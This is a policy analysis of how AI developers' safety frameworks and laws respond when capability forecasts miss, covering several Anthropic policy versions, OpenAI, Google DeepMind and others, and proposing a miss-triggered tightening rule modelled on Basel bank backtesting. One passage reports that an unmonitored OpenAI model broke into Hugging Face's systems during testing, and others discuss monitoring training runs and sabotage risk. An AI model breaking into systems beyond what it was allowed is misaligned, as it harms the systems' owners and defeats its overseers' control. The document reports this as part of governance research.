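Most of Anthropic's responses to Mythos Preview were voluntary. Its safety framework required it to publish an analysis of the stronger model, but did not require it to respond to a failed forecast by testing the next model sooner, keeping a larger buffer or adding safeguards. Other leading developers' frameworks leave them about as much discretion, though a few provisions come closer to tying precautions to forecasting errors.

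A framework can treat a miss in four ways. The first is *automatic tightening*, in which a rule fixed in advance makes safeguards, buffers or tests stricter once the developer records a miss, without a new decision. The second is a required review or report, after which people decide what to change. A framework can also permit a response without requiring one, or have no provision for misses.

Most frameworks have rules that apply automatically when a model reaches a capability threshold, not when a forecast fails. Suppose the threshold is 100 points on some test. A developer that forecasts 104 for its next model and gets 104 must add safeguards, although its forecast was perfect. Another developer forecasts 70 and gets 90. The threshold rule doesn't require it to do anything, although it missed by 20 points and a second miss of that size could put its next model well over the threshold.

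### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework of this kind, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at the time at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model approached a level whose safeguards were not ready.

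The buffer was a multiple of *effective compute*, roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in methods. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed for a given result, the same training run counts for twice as much. Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that they gave warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it ran them after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test, which left a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for error. On a logarithmic scale this is the earlier formula for a buffer:

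ln 6 = ln 4 + ln 1.5, or 1.79 = 1.39 + 0.41 (rounded)

The first term on the right covers expected growth and the second covers mistakes. If a model was more than 1.5 times as capable as the tests showed, it could cross the threshold before anyone tested it again.

The 2023 policy responded automatically to faster progress but not to less reliable forecasts. It called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so if effective compute started to grow twice as fast, tests would come twice as often. The error allowance would stay at 1.5 however badly the last forecast had failed.

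The adjustment was also incomplete. Anthropic tracked effective compute through measures such as loss, which miss much of the improvement from fine-tuning and better tools. To cover those gains, it also required a test at least every three months. That interval is fixed, so if gains after pretraining come twice as fast, a model improves twice as much between tests.

The policy also required internal forecasts before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. Anthropic described these forecasts as a way to inform executives and the board. It explicitly said they were not hard commitments, and a wrong forecast had no consequence by itself.

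Anthropic's policy called for a post-mortem and a policy change after two more serious errors. The first was a model passing the next safety level during training. Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them. After a detailed post-mortem, Anthropic would soon change the policy to make a repeat less likely, for example by requiring more frequent or more thorough tests. The second error was poor elicitation, meaning that a model already in use turned out to have abilities that the tests had missed. Anthropic would then stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

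Anthropic has not since come closer to automatic tightening after a missed forecast. Even this requirement only meant that something had to change, and people would have decided what. It also applied only when a model had already crossed the ASL-3 threshold because of a forecasting error, so a model that far exceeded its forecast but stayed below ASL-3 would not have triggered it.

### How the buffer became an estimate

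After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer, because current techniques could not support a confident prediction. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking.

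Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month limit to six months. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how far abilities might rise. Anthropic would now make a reasoned case that each model was far enough from every threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously became a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation, and no longer triggered stricter safeguards by itself.

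The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasons. A three-month cycle had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the buffer's exact size with confidence.

Both reasons are credible, but they have opposite effects on the required buffer. Better tests reduce the error allowance e in the buffer formula, while a longer interval increases the growth term. If abilities rise by g points a month, waiting three more months between tests adds 3g points of growth, so better testing must reduce the error allowance by at least that much to keep the buffer from growing. The change log gives no figure for the growth rate or the reduction in error. Doubt about the size of a buffer is a weak reason for dropping the number, since a developer that cannot predict well needs a larger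 margin.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the staff who tested a model also informally forecast how it would do in the next round of testing and how much elicitation techniques might improve. Anthropic hoped to refine these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, but the policy attached no consequence to a failed forecast. It also excluded one kind of surprise, since a model passed if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", although Anthropic included some headroom for later modification.

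Two other provisions let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the rules stricter. The officer could order a full round of tests at any time. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit the next training step to less than the usual fourfold increase. That second power would have been useful to a developer that had just missed a forecast, but it applied only when a model was close to a threshold, and one person decided whether to use it.

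### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Version 2.2 required Anthropic, by default, to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period in which no one could show that the model was close to the threshold either.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those working without the model scored 25 per cent on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, with wide margins of error. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for earlier models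 but could not do so for Opus 4. It added classifiers that screen conversations about such weapons in real time, and tightened security against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, scored lower and stayed at ASL-2.

A missed forecast can trigger a rule of this kind indirectly, by making the developer less certain of its measurements. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a developer must be 95 per cent sure that its model is below it. The model scores 90, and the developer estimates that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is two standard deviations away, so the developer is about 98 per cent sure and the model passes. If a recent surprise leads the developer to double its error estimate to 10, the threshold is only one standard deviation away. The developer is then only about 84 per cent sure and must add safeguards, even though the model's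 score has not changed.

The middle step is weak because nothing obliges the developer to double its error estimate. Version 2.2 set no confidence level, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used their judgement to decide whether the company had made its case. The safeguards then followed automatically from their conclusion.

Much depended on that judgement when Anthropic applied its research thresholds to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company determined that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Someone applying the default strictly could have concluded that Anthropic had failed to make its case. Anthropic instead kept its determination and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model,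 as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The report covered much of what the threshold would have required, so the practical difference may have been small.

The default also did not determine what the safeguards had to include. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, and its one substantive change was that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak makes possible more readily than theft does. That may well be right, but the company still relaxed part of the standard just before it first had to meet it.

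### What Anthropic's current policy requires

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole structure of its safety framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, effective from 8 July, as the latest.

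Version 3.4 no longer has a test interval measured in effective compute. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

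A single large jump would probably trigger one of these duties, as it did with Mythos Preview. However, the policy compares a new model with earlier models, not with the forecast. If Anthropic expects a gain of 10 points and gets 10, it must publish an analysis even though its forecast was correct. If it expects no gain and gets 3, its forecast was wrong, but it may not have to publish anything, because the policy gives no number for "significantly" and 3 points may not qualify. The 30 days start only when the company makes its determination, which has no deadline. This duty also requires only an analysis, so Anthropic could publish on time without changing any safeguards.

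In its risk reports, Anthropic must also look back at changes in its safeguards, goals it failed to meet, and decisions to use new models internally between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. A capability surprise could easily come up in this review. But the review doesn't have to cover past capability forecasts, so Anthropic can meet the requirement without comparing its predictions with the results.

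The strongest consequences in version 3.4 come from the threshold for automated AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, and if three further things are true:

- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
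- It is plausible that automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

If gains in computing power and algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which makes training 81 times (9²) more effective.

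A jump the size of Mythos Preview's would fall short on observed progress alone, because it raises a year's gain to 19.4 index points, only 1.4 times the old rate. A one-time jump in level also fails the last condition because it doesn't suggest further acceleration. If people rather than AI made the advance, as Anthropic concluded in April, it fails the condition on automation too.

A surprise that AI did little to cause can make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose three generations of models improve at 19.4 points a year, including the jump, without significant help from AI. That becomes the fastest extended rate on record, so the threshold, which is double that rate, rises to 38.8 points a year. This follows from the threshold's purpose, which is to detect AI systems speeding up their own development. The July revision went further in this direction, and Anthropic would not count the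 threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

Because the threshold includes the word "expect", Anthropic can meet it on a forecast alone, as it did in November, so a surprise can also count by changing the forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's securities filings changed in the two weeks before. In late October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, thereby admitting to investors that it had missed a forecast.

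Developers who act on an expectation don't have to wait for benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But acting early also makes the quality of the forecast more important. As Zinner points out, METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders therefore cannot check later whether the expectation came true. Version 3.4 has no procedure for an expectation that turns out to be wrong.

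Once a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, systematically examine its models' alignment, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It must also keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. An external reviewer must assess any risk report covering such a model if the public version has important omissions.

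Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in limited circumstances. The company must hold back development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case for its safety. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close in capability and some are less careful, the policy permits a delay but doesn't require one. The measures Dario Amodei announced at the end of November were voluntary.

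### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version dropped the fixed compute multiple. It applies to new or updated systems that could plausibly reach a threshold, and its examples include a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. In that case the surprise itself is the reason for an assessment, which is rare in safety frameworks. The action required after the assessment still depends on whether the model has reached a threshold.

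The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also has a threshold for AI that improves itself. One way to meet it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Unlike Anthropic's test, this one measures acceleration that has already happened, so it is less vulnerable to a bad forecast but gives later warning. A research agent better than any human scientist would also meet the threshold, and that test can give earlier warning.

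OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate reasons why the company tightened its safeguards in August 2026. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the critical level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety framework.

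*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the break-in because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The new system checks every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks, put its largest run on hold and began to rewrite its safety framework.

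The framework did not require OpenAI to respond to its own underestimate in this way, but the response made monitoring less discretionary. Monitoring used to depend on someone's view of how dangerous a particular model might be. It now runs for all models above the Sol level, regardless of what anyone predicts. A wrong forecast can still matter if staff mistakenly place a new model below that level.

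OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that, after further tests, Astra had met the critical level, the first model OpenAI had classified that way. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards, and would have done so even if OpenAI had predicted the result exactly.

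Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to addressing a failed forecast directly. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version dropped those figures. Google now sets an alert level on each test, below the dangerous level, to warn that a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or move the alert level if the rate of progress suggests its buffer is no longer adequate.

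That provision addresses the right problem because it allows a miss to change both the interval and the buffer before any model crosses a threshold. Google's response to Gemini 2.5 Pro was of this kind. But the word "may" makes these changes optional, and the framework does not define an inadequate buffer or specify how far the alert level should move. It is also unclear whether a sudden rise in measurement error would count if the rate of progress had not changed.

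The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 do not specify any consequence for a missed forecast. Under its framework, Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes and then assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough, Meta stops development. xAI set numerical limits, such as requiring that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This limit is a test of the safeguards, so a model could become far more capable than xAI expected and still meet it.

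### Legal duties to forecast and reassess

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring forecasts from AI developers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter must divide serious risks into tiers, usually by capability. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

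Developers submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can later compare the forecast dates in them with what happened. Voluntary frameworks don't create such a record. If a developer expected to reach a tier in 2028 and reached it in 2026, the office can see that the forecast was off by two years. The code doesn't prescribe a penalty or tighter requirements for the miss itself.

The code connects past errors with future precautions in one place, where it requires developers to build a safety margin into their tiers to allow for uncertainty. It lists poor elicitation, later gains in capability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples of that uncertainty. A developer whose last three assessments were too low should therefore find it hard to justify the margin it used before, and would need a larger e in the buffer formula. The code doesn't specify how much larger,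 so two developers with the same record could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have grounds to think that a framework has become inadequate. Such grounds include a serious incident or a model that has developed, or is likely to develop, materially different capabilities. Developers must also update the report on an individual model if their case for its safety has materially weakened, for instance because new tools or more computing power at run time have made it more capable. A model that greatly exceeded its forecast would probably lead to a review under at least one of these provisions, but one that fell short probably would not.

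California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, tests models and decides when to update the framework. Developers must review it once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Each developer writes its own criteria for updates, which could include a missed forecast, but the law does not require that. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An unexpectedly high test score does not count as such an incident.

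California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a tightening rule in one of these frameworks would be enforceable until the developer amended it. That could make the rule more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Anthropic handles these requirements in separate compliance documents, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically be enforceable in the same way.

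California's definition of a frontier model could also exclude some models that surprise their developers. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach, and better algorithms could produce surprising capabilities below that level. A developer that has trained a larger model must still publish a framework.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to forecast capabilities or to take any particular action when a forecast fails.

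### The provisions compared

| Framework or law | What sets the provision off | What follows | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model passes the next safety level during training | Locked weights, post-mortem and a change of policy | Required review |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The company cannot show that a model is below a threshold | Safeguards for the next level | Automatic tightening, but tied to a threshold |
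| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model is just below a threshold | The officer may shorten the next training step | Discretion |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model is significantly more capable or riskier than its predecessors | Published analysis | Required report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An update is unexpectedly capable | Assessment against the thresholds | Required review |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Progress makes the buffer inadequate | Google may test more often or move the alert level | Discretion |
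| Meta and xAI, 2025 | No provision for a missed forecast | – | Silence |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities change materially | Reassessment, with a margin that allows for past errors | Required review |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No provision for a missed forecast | Only the regular review of the framework | Silence |

None of these provisions automatically makes safeguards, buffers or tests stricter because a forecast failed. The only one that tightened requirements without a further decision was the default behind the ASL-3 activation, which version 3.0 removed. Several of the others would apply if a model turned out to be much more capable than forecast, but almost none would apply if a developer had only become worse at forecasting, with errors in both directions.

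### Why developers want room to judge

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that precise rules require more than the science can support, as the sixfold buffer and the three-month limit did. A number that nobody can verify gives false assurance, and a rushed test can miss the abilities it is meant to find. Anthropic also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

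The other argument is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will determine how fast the technology advances, and more careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. On this view, a strict rule that binds only one company could make the world less safe.

The competitive argument is stronger against long pauses than against better forecasting. A company that paused for several months could lose its position. Writing down a forecast, comparing it with the result and widening the next range would take little effort, and would not help a rival much if the details stayed with an external reviewer. Monitoring like OpenAI's falls in between, because it takes a fifth of the computing power. The arguments against binding pauses therefore do not explain why these frameworks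 also lack the easier measures.

Outside reaction to the 2026 rewrite was mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the new reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. GovAI's researchers worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. The review that marked one developer down for an unexplained buffer, which nobody outside the company can check, was more critical.

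A developer can also change its rules as its models get close to triggering them. Anthropic redefined its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It described the April change as mostly clarification and the July change as a response to questions raised in discussion, adding that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. Nothing suggests that either change was meant to avoid the threshold, which the company reported meeting in November. But the same freedom would let a developer that had missed a forecast weaken a rule requiring stricter precautions just as the rule was about to apply.

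Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models scale. The company is also preparing a policy on the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap suggests that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with rules on how fast research proceeds.

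## How a rule that tightens after a miss could work

Bank regulators have used a rule of this kind since the 1990s. When a bank's trading losses exceed its own forecasts too often, the bank must hold more capital, according to a scale the regulators fixed beforehand. Experience with that rule offers some guidance on how a similar one might work for AI developers.

### The Basel backtesting rule

Large banks forecast their trading losses every day. A bank's *value at risk* is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If that figure stays at $10 million all year and the forecasts are accurate, the bank should lose more than $10 million on two or three of the year's roughly 250 trading days.

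Regulators let banks use these forecasts to calculate how much capital they need, which gives banks a reason to forecast low. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, designed its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) to remove that reason. Every quarter, the bank counts the days out of the last 250 on which it lost more than its value at risk. In simplified form, its required capital is its value at risk times a multiplier that rises with the count.

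| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Chance that an accurate bank has at least this many | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | – | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 10.8% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 4.1% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.4% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.4% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.1% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

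The current multipliers come from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which calls the middle zone amber. They apply to a different measure, the average loss on the worst days, but the percentage increases have hardly changed. In both versions, five misses raise the multiplier by 13 per cent and ten by a third.

The committee chose increases large enough to make up for the forecasting error. With five misses in 250 days, the bank's figure covered 98 per cent of days instead of 99. If losses follow a normal distribution, a figure that covers 99 per cent is about 1.14 times as large as one that covers 98, and 3 × 1.14 is roughly 3.4.

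No single cut-off works well. A cut-off of five misses wrongly flags 10.8 per cent of accurate banks, yet fails to flag 44 per cent of banks that miss twice as often as they should. A cut-off of ten almost never flags an accurate bank, but fails to flag 97 per cent of the banks that miss twice as often. The committee therefore used three zones. In the original yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can show its model is sound. In the red zone, it rises automatically except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

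### Misses that come together

The count doesn't reflect how close together the misses are. A bank with five misses spread over a year gets the same multiplier as one with five in a single week, although the second bank is in much more danger of failing.

Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, describe a test for clustering that Christoffersen published in 1998. It compares two rates:

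π₀₁ = the chance of a miss on the day after no miss

π₁₁ = the chance of a miss on the day after a miss

If misses are independent, the two rates are equal. The test measures how much better the record fits two separate rates than one shared rate:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with two rates − log-likelihood with one rate)

In a large sample of independent misses, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a bank has five misses in 250 days. If no two fall on consecutive days, LR is about 0.2. If all five fall on consecutive days, LR is about 31, because four of the five misses are followed by a miss the next day, compared with one of the 244 other days.

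This test detects only misses on consecutive days. Christoffersen and Pelletier propose examining the gaps between misses instead, because clustering produces too many very short and very long gaps. Their test detected clustering more reliably in realistic simulations, but misses are so rare that even several years of daily data contain few.

Real banks' misses do cluster. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had miss rates statistically consistent with one day in a hundred. But almost all the misses came after the crisis began in June 2007, and every bank failed the test of whether its misses were independent of one another. The banks based their forecasts on one to five years of market history, so the forecasts adjusted slowly.

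O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a type of model that widens its range immediately after a large gain or loss and then gradually narrows it. Its misses during the crisis did not cluster, although they were still too frequent. It also widened its range too much after very large one-day losses. The lack of clustering is good evidence that widening a range straight after a surprise can prevent a run of misses, at least where turbulence persists and forecasters can learn from daily data how much to widen it.

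### How banks responded to the rule

In quiet periods, many banks forecast such large losses that they almost never missed. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found two misses in 7,354 trading days at six Canadian banks, when accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. They attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how much gains in one business offset losses in another. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, Manganelli (2001) notes that supervisors penalise errors in only one direction.

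Some of the apparent accuracy came from poor scoring. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that many banks tested their forecasts against profits that included fees and same-day trading, which value at risk does not cover. Fee income can hide a trading loss, so a faulty model may pass the test.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) conclude in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that banks understate their risk when capital is scarce, the opposite of what the cautious Canadian banks did. They examined 497 quarterly reports by large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more misses in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter.

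Banks just over the line between the green and yellow zones had almost five times as many misses in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that banks under the line forecast carefully to avoid crossing it, while those already over it have less to lose from another miss. A rule for AI developers should therefore reserve some consequences for the second miss.

Regulators suspended the rule in 2020. The largest US banks averaged 6.3 misses each in the first quarter, when the pandemic hit financial markets. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues report in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021) that the misses would have raised US banks' required capital by $3.3 billion. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending less during a downturn, so they let banks keep their old multipliers until the end of September. They then permanently excluded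 every miss between 6 and 27 March.

The regulators justified the relief by attributing the misses to the market rather than to the banks' models. Abboud and colleagues tested six standard models on a simple mixed portfolio, and even the best had six misses in the quarter. The regulators still counted misses outside the March window, which they traced mostly to month-end adjustments or to risks peculiar to one bank. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority ended its own temporary relief on 30 September 2020. After that, a bank had to apply to exclude a miss that its model had not caused.

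That excuse would be much weaker for AI. The bank rule is meant to penalise banks for poor models, so leniency makes sense when a shock makes every model fail. A rule for AI developers would be meant to keep safeguards ahead of dangerous abilities, whoever was to blame for the bad forecast. If a new training method surprised all developers, perhaps none of them would be at fault, but their next models would still be harder to predict.

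### The small-sample problem

A bank tests 250 forecasts a year. A developer with four releases a year would need more than 60 years to test as many, so it must act on far weaker evidence.

In this example, a developer states a range for each model that should contain 90 per cent of results. The table gives the chance that each of three possible rules is triggered at least once in eight releases. The middle column is for a developer whose true miss rate is 30 per cent, and the last is for one whose errors are typically three times as large as it believes. All the calculations assume that misses are independent, and those in the last row and last column also assume normally distributed errors.

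| Trigger | Accurate ranges | 30% miss rate | Errors three times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss of the 90% range | 57% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Two misses of the 90% range | 19% | 74% | 99% |
| One miss of the 99% range | 8% | 59% | 98% |

A one-miss rule flags nearly all the bad forecasters but also more than half of the good ones. A two-miss rule cuts the false-alarm rate to 19 per cent but takes longer to trigger. At a miss rate of 30 per cent, the first miss comes after 3.3 releases on average and the second after 6.7, or about 10 and 20 months at four releases a year.

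The two-miss rule also gives no protection for the release right after the first miss. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent states, one miss raised the chance of another large upward miss from 1.7 to 10.7 per cent. A second miss of the same size would raise it only to about 15 per cent, so most of the increase comes from the first miss.

The rule works better if it accounts for the size of a miss. Tightening after a single miss of the 99 per cent range produces fewer false alarms than tightening after two ordinary misses, and it is almost as good at catching a developer whose errors are three times too large. It is worse at catching moderate overconfidence, and developers will find a 99 per cent range hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. The best compromise is probably to use all three triggers, with light precautions after one ordinary miss and burdensome ones after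 a second miss or a very large one.

Christoffersen's test would be no use with only eight releases. They contain seven consecutive pairs, and a developer with accurate ranges and independent misses would expect only 0.07 cases of one miss directly following another. A rule for AI developers therefore has to allow for clustering without statistical proof of it.

### How large a buffer to keep

The buffer has to cover expected growth between tests plus an allowance for error. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index was rising by 13.6 points a year. A developer that tests every two months would need

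13.6 × 2/12 = 2.3 points

for expected progress alone. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the trend. Allowing for one more miss of that size gives

2.3 + 5.8 = 8.1 points

At the old rate, 8.1 points is about seven months of progress, so the developer would have to finish its safeguards about five months earlier than with the smaller buffer. Testing every month instead of every two months would reduce the 8.1-point buffer by only 1.1 points, because a jump can arrive all at once with a new model.

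Whether the extra 5.8 points are worthwhile depends on what they cost and what they prevent. Let D be the cost of having safeguards five months early, including any delay to the product. Let L be the expected harm if a model crosses the threshold before its safeguards are ready, and let p be the chance of a miss large enough to cause that. The larger buffer is worthwhile if

p × L > D

Suppose D is $50 million, L is $1 billion, and p rises after a miss from 1.7 to 10.7 per cent, as in the example of calm and turbulent states. Before the miss, the larger buffer would prevent an expected $17 million of harm, which is less than its cost. After the miss, it would prevent an expected $107 million, about twice its cost.

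Nobody can estimate L, the possible harm, with much confidence, but a developer may be able to judge its ratio to D, the cost of delay. With these probabilities, the larger buffer is worthwhile before a miss only if L is more than about 59 times D. After a miss, L need only be about 9 times D. A tightening rule is useful for precautions whose ratio falls between those two values. If L is a thousand times D, the developer should keep the large buffer permanently. If L is only five times D, the buffer isn't worthwhile even after a miss.

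Both terms in the buffer calculation are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it examined. If the rate of 13.6 points a year doubled, the allowance for two months of progress would be 4.5 points and the total buffer would grow to 10.3.

The units are also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which a degree always represents the same difference in temperature. A gain of 5.8 points might mean a large increase in hacking ability at one level and a very small one at another. A developer would do better to set each buffer on a test of the relevant dangerous skill, though it could still use the general index to decide when its forecasts have become less reliable.

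### What to decide in advance

No leading developer has published such a rule, so the version here is an illustration. It combines parts of the Basel rule with steps that AI developers have taken voluntarily.

Before training begins, the developer deposits a forecast with an outside body. The forecast gives a central estimate, a 90 per cent range and a 99 per cent range for one general index and for one test of each dangerous skill. It also specifies the version of the index, the tools the model may use and the token budget, to prevent later disputes about what the forecast meant. The developer may revise its forecast during training as it sees how the model is progressing, but the rule applies to the original because safeguards can take months to prepare.

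The current Basel standard counts a day as a miss if the bank has no forecast or no result for it. An AI rule needs the same provision, or a developer could avoid misses by not making forecasts.

An outside evaluator should score the forecast, since the developer has an interest in the result. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data, so outside scoring is feasible.

Banks now count their misses in two ways. One count uses the actual trading result, and the other uses the result the bank would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions. The larger count determines the multiplier. An evaluator could similarly test each model twice, once with exactly the tools and budget in the forecast and once with the best elicitation available. The first score tests the forecast fairly, and the second may reveal an ability that the forecast's conditions would have hidden. The evaluator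 would record a miss if either score fell outside the forecast range.

A downward miss, where a model turns out weaker than expected, is evidence of unreliable forecasting, so developers should widen the next forecast range and increase the error allowance in the buffer. But it doesn't justify restricting the model, so the last two rows of this table apply only to upward misses.

| Precaution | After one miss of the 90% range | After a second miss within eight releases, or one miss of the 99% range |
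|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Add the size of the miss | Add the size of the largest miss |
| Evaluation interval | Halve it | Complete all dangerous-capability tests before wide internal use |
| Internal use | 24-hour review before wide use | 14-day wait before the model helps with capabilities research |
| Release | No change | Selected partners only, until the evaluator accepts an explanation of the miss |

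Anthropic has already tried the review, the 14-day wait and a release limited to partners. Under the rule, a developer would not have to decide on these measures again in the weeks after a surprise, when it has a valuable new model and strong reasons to use it.

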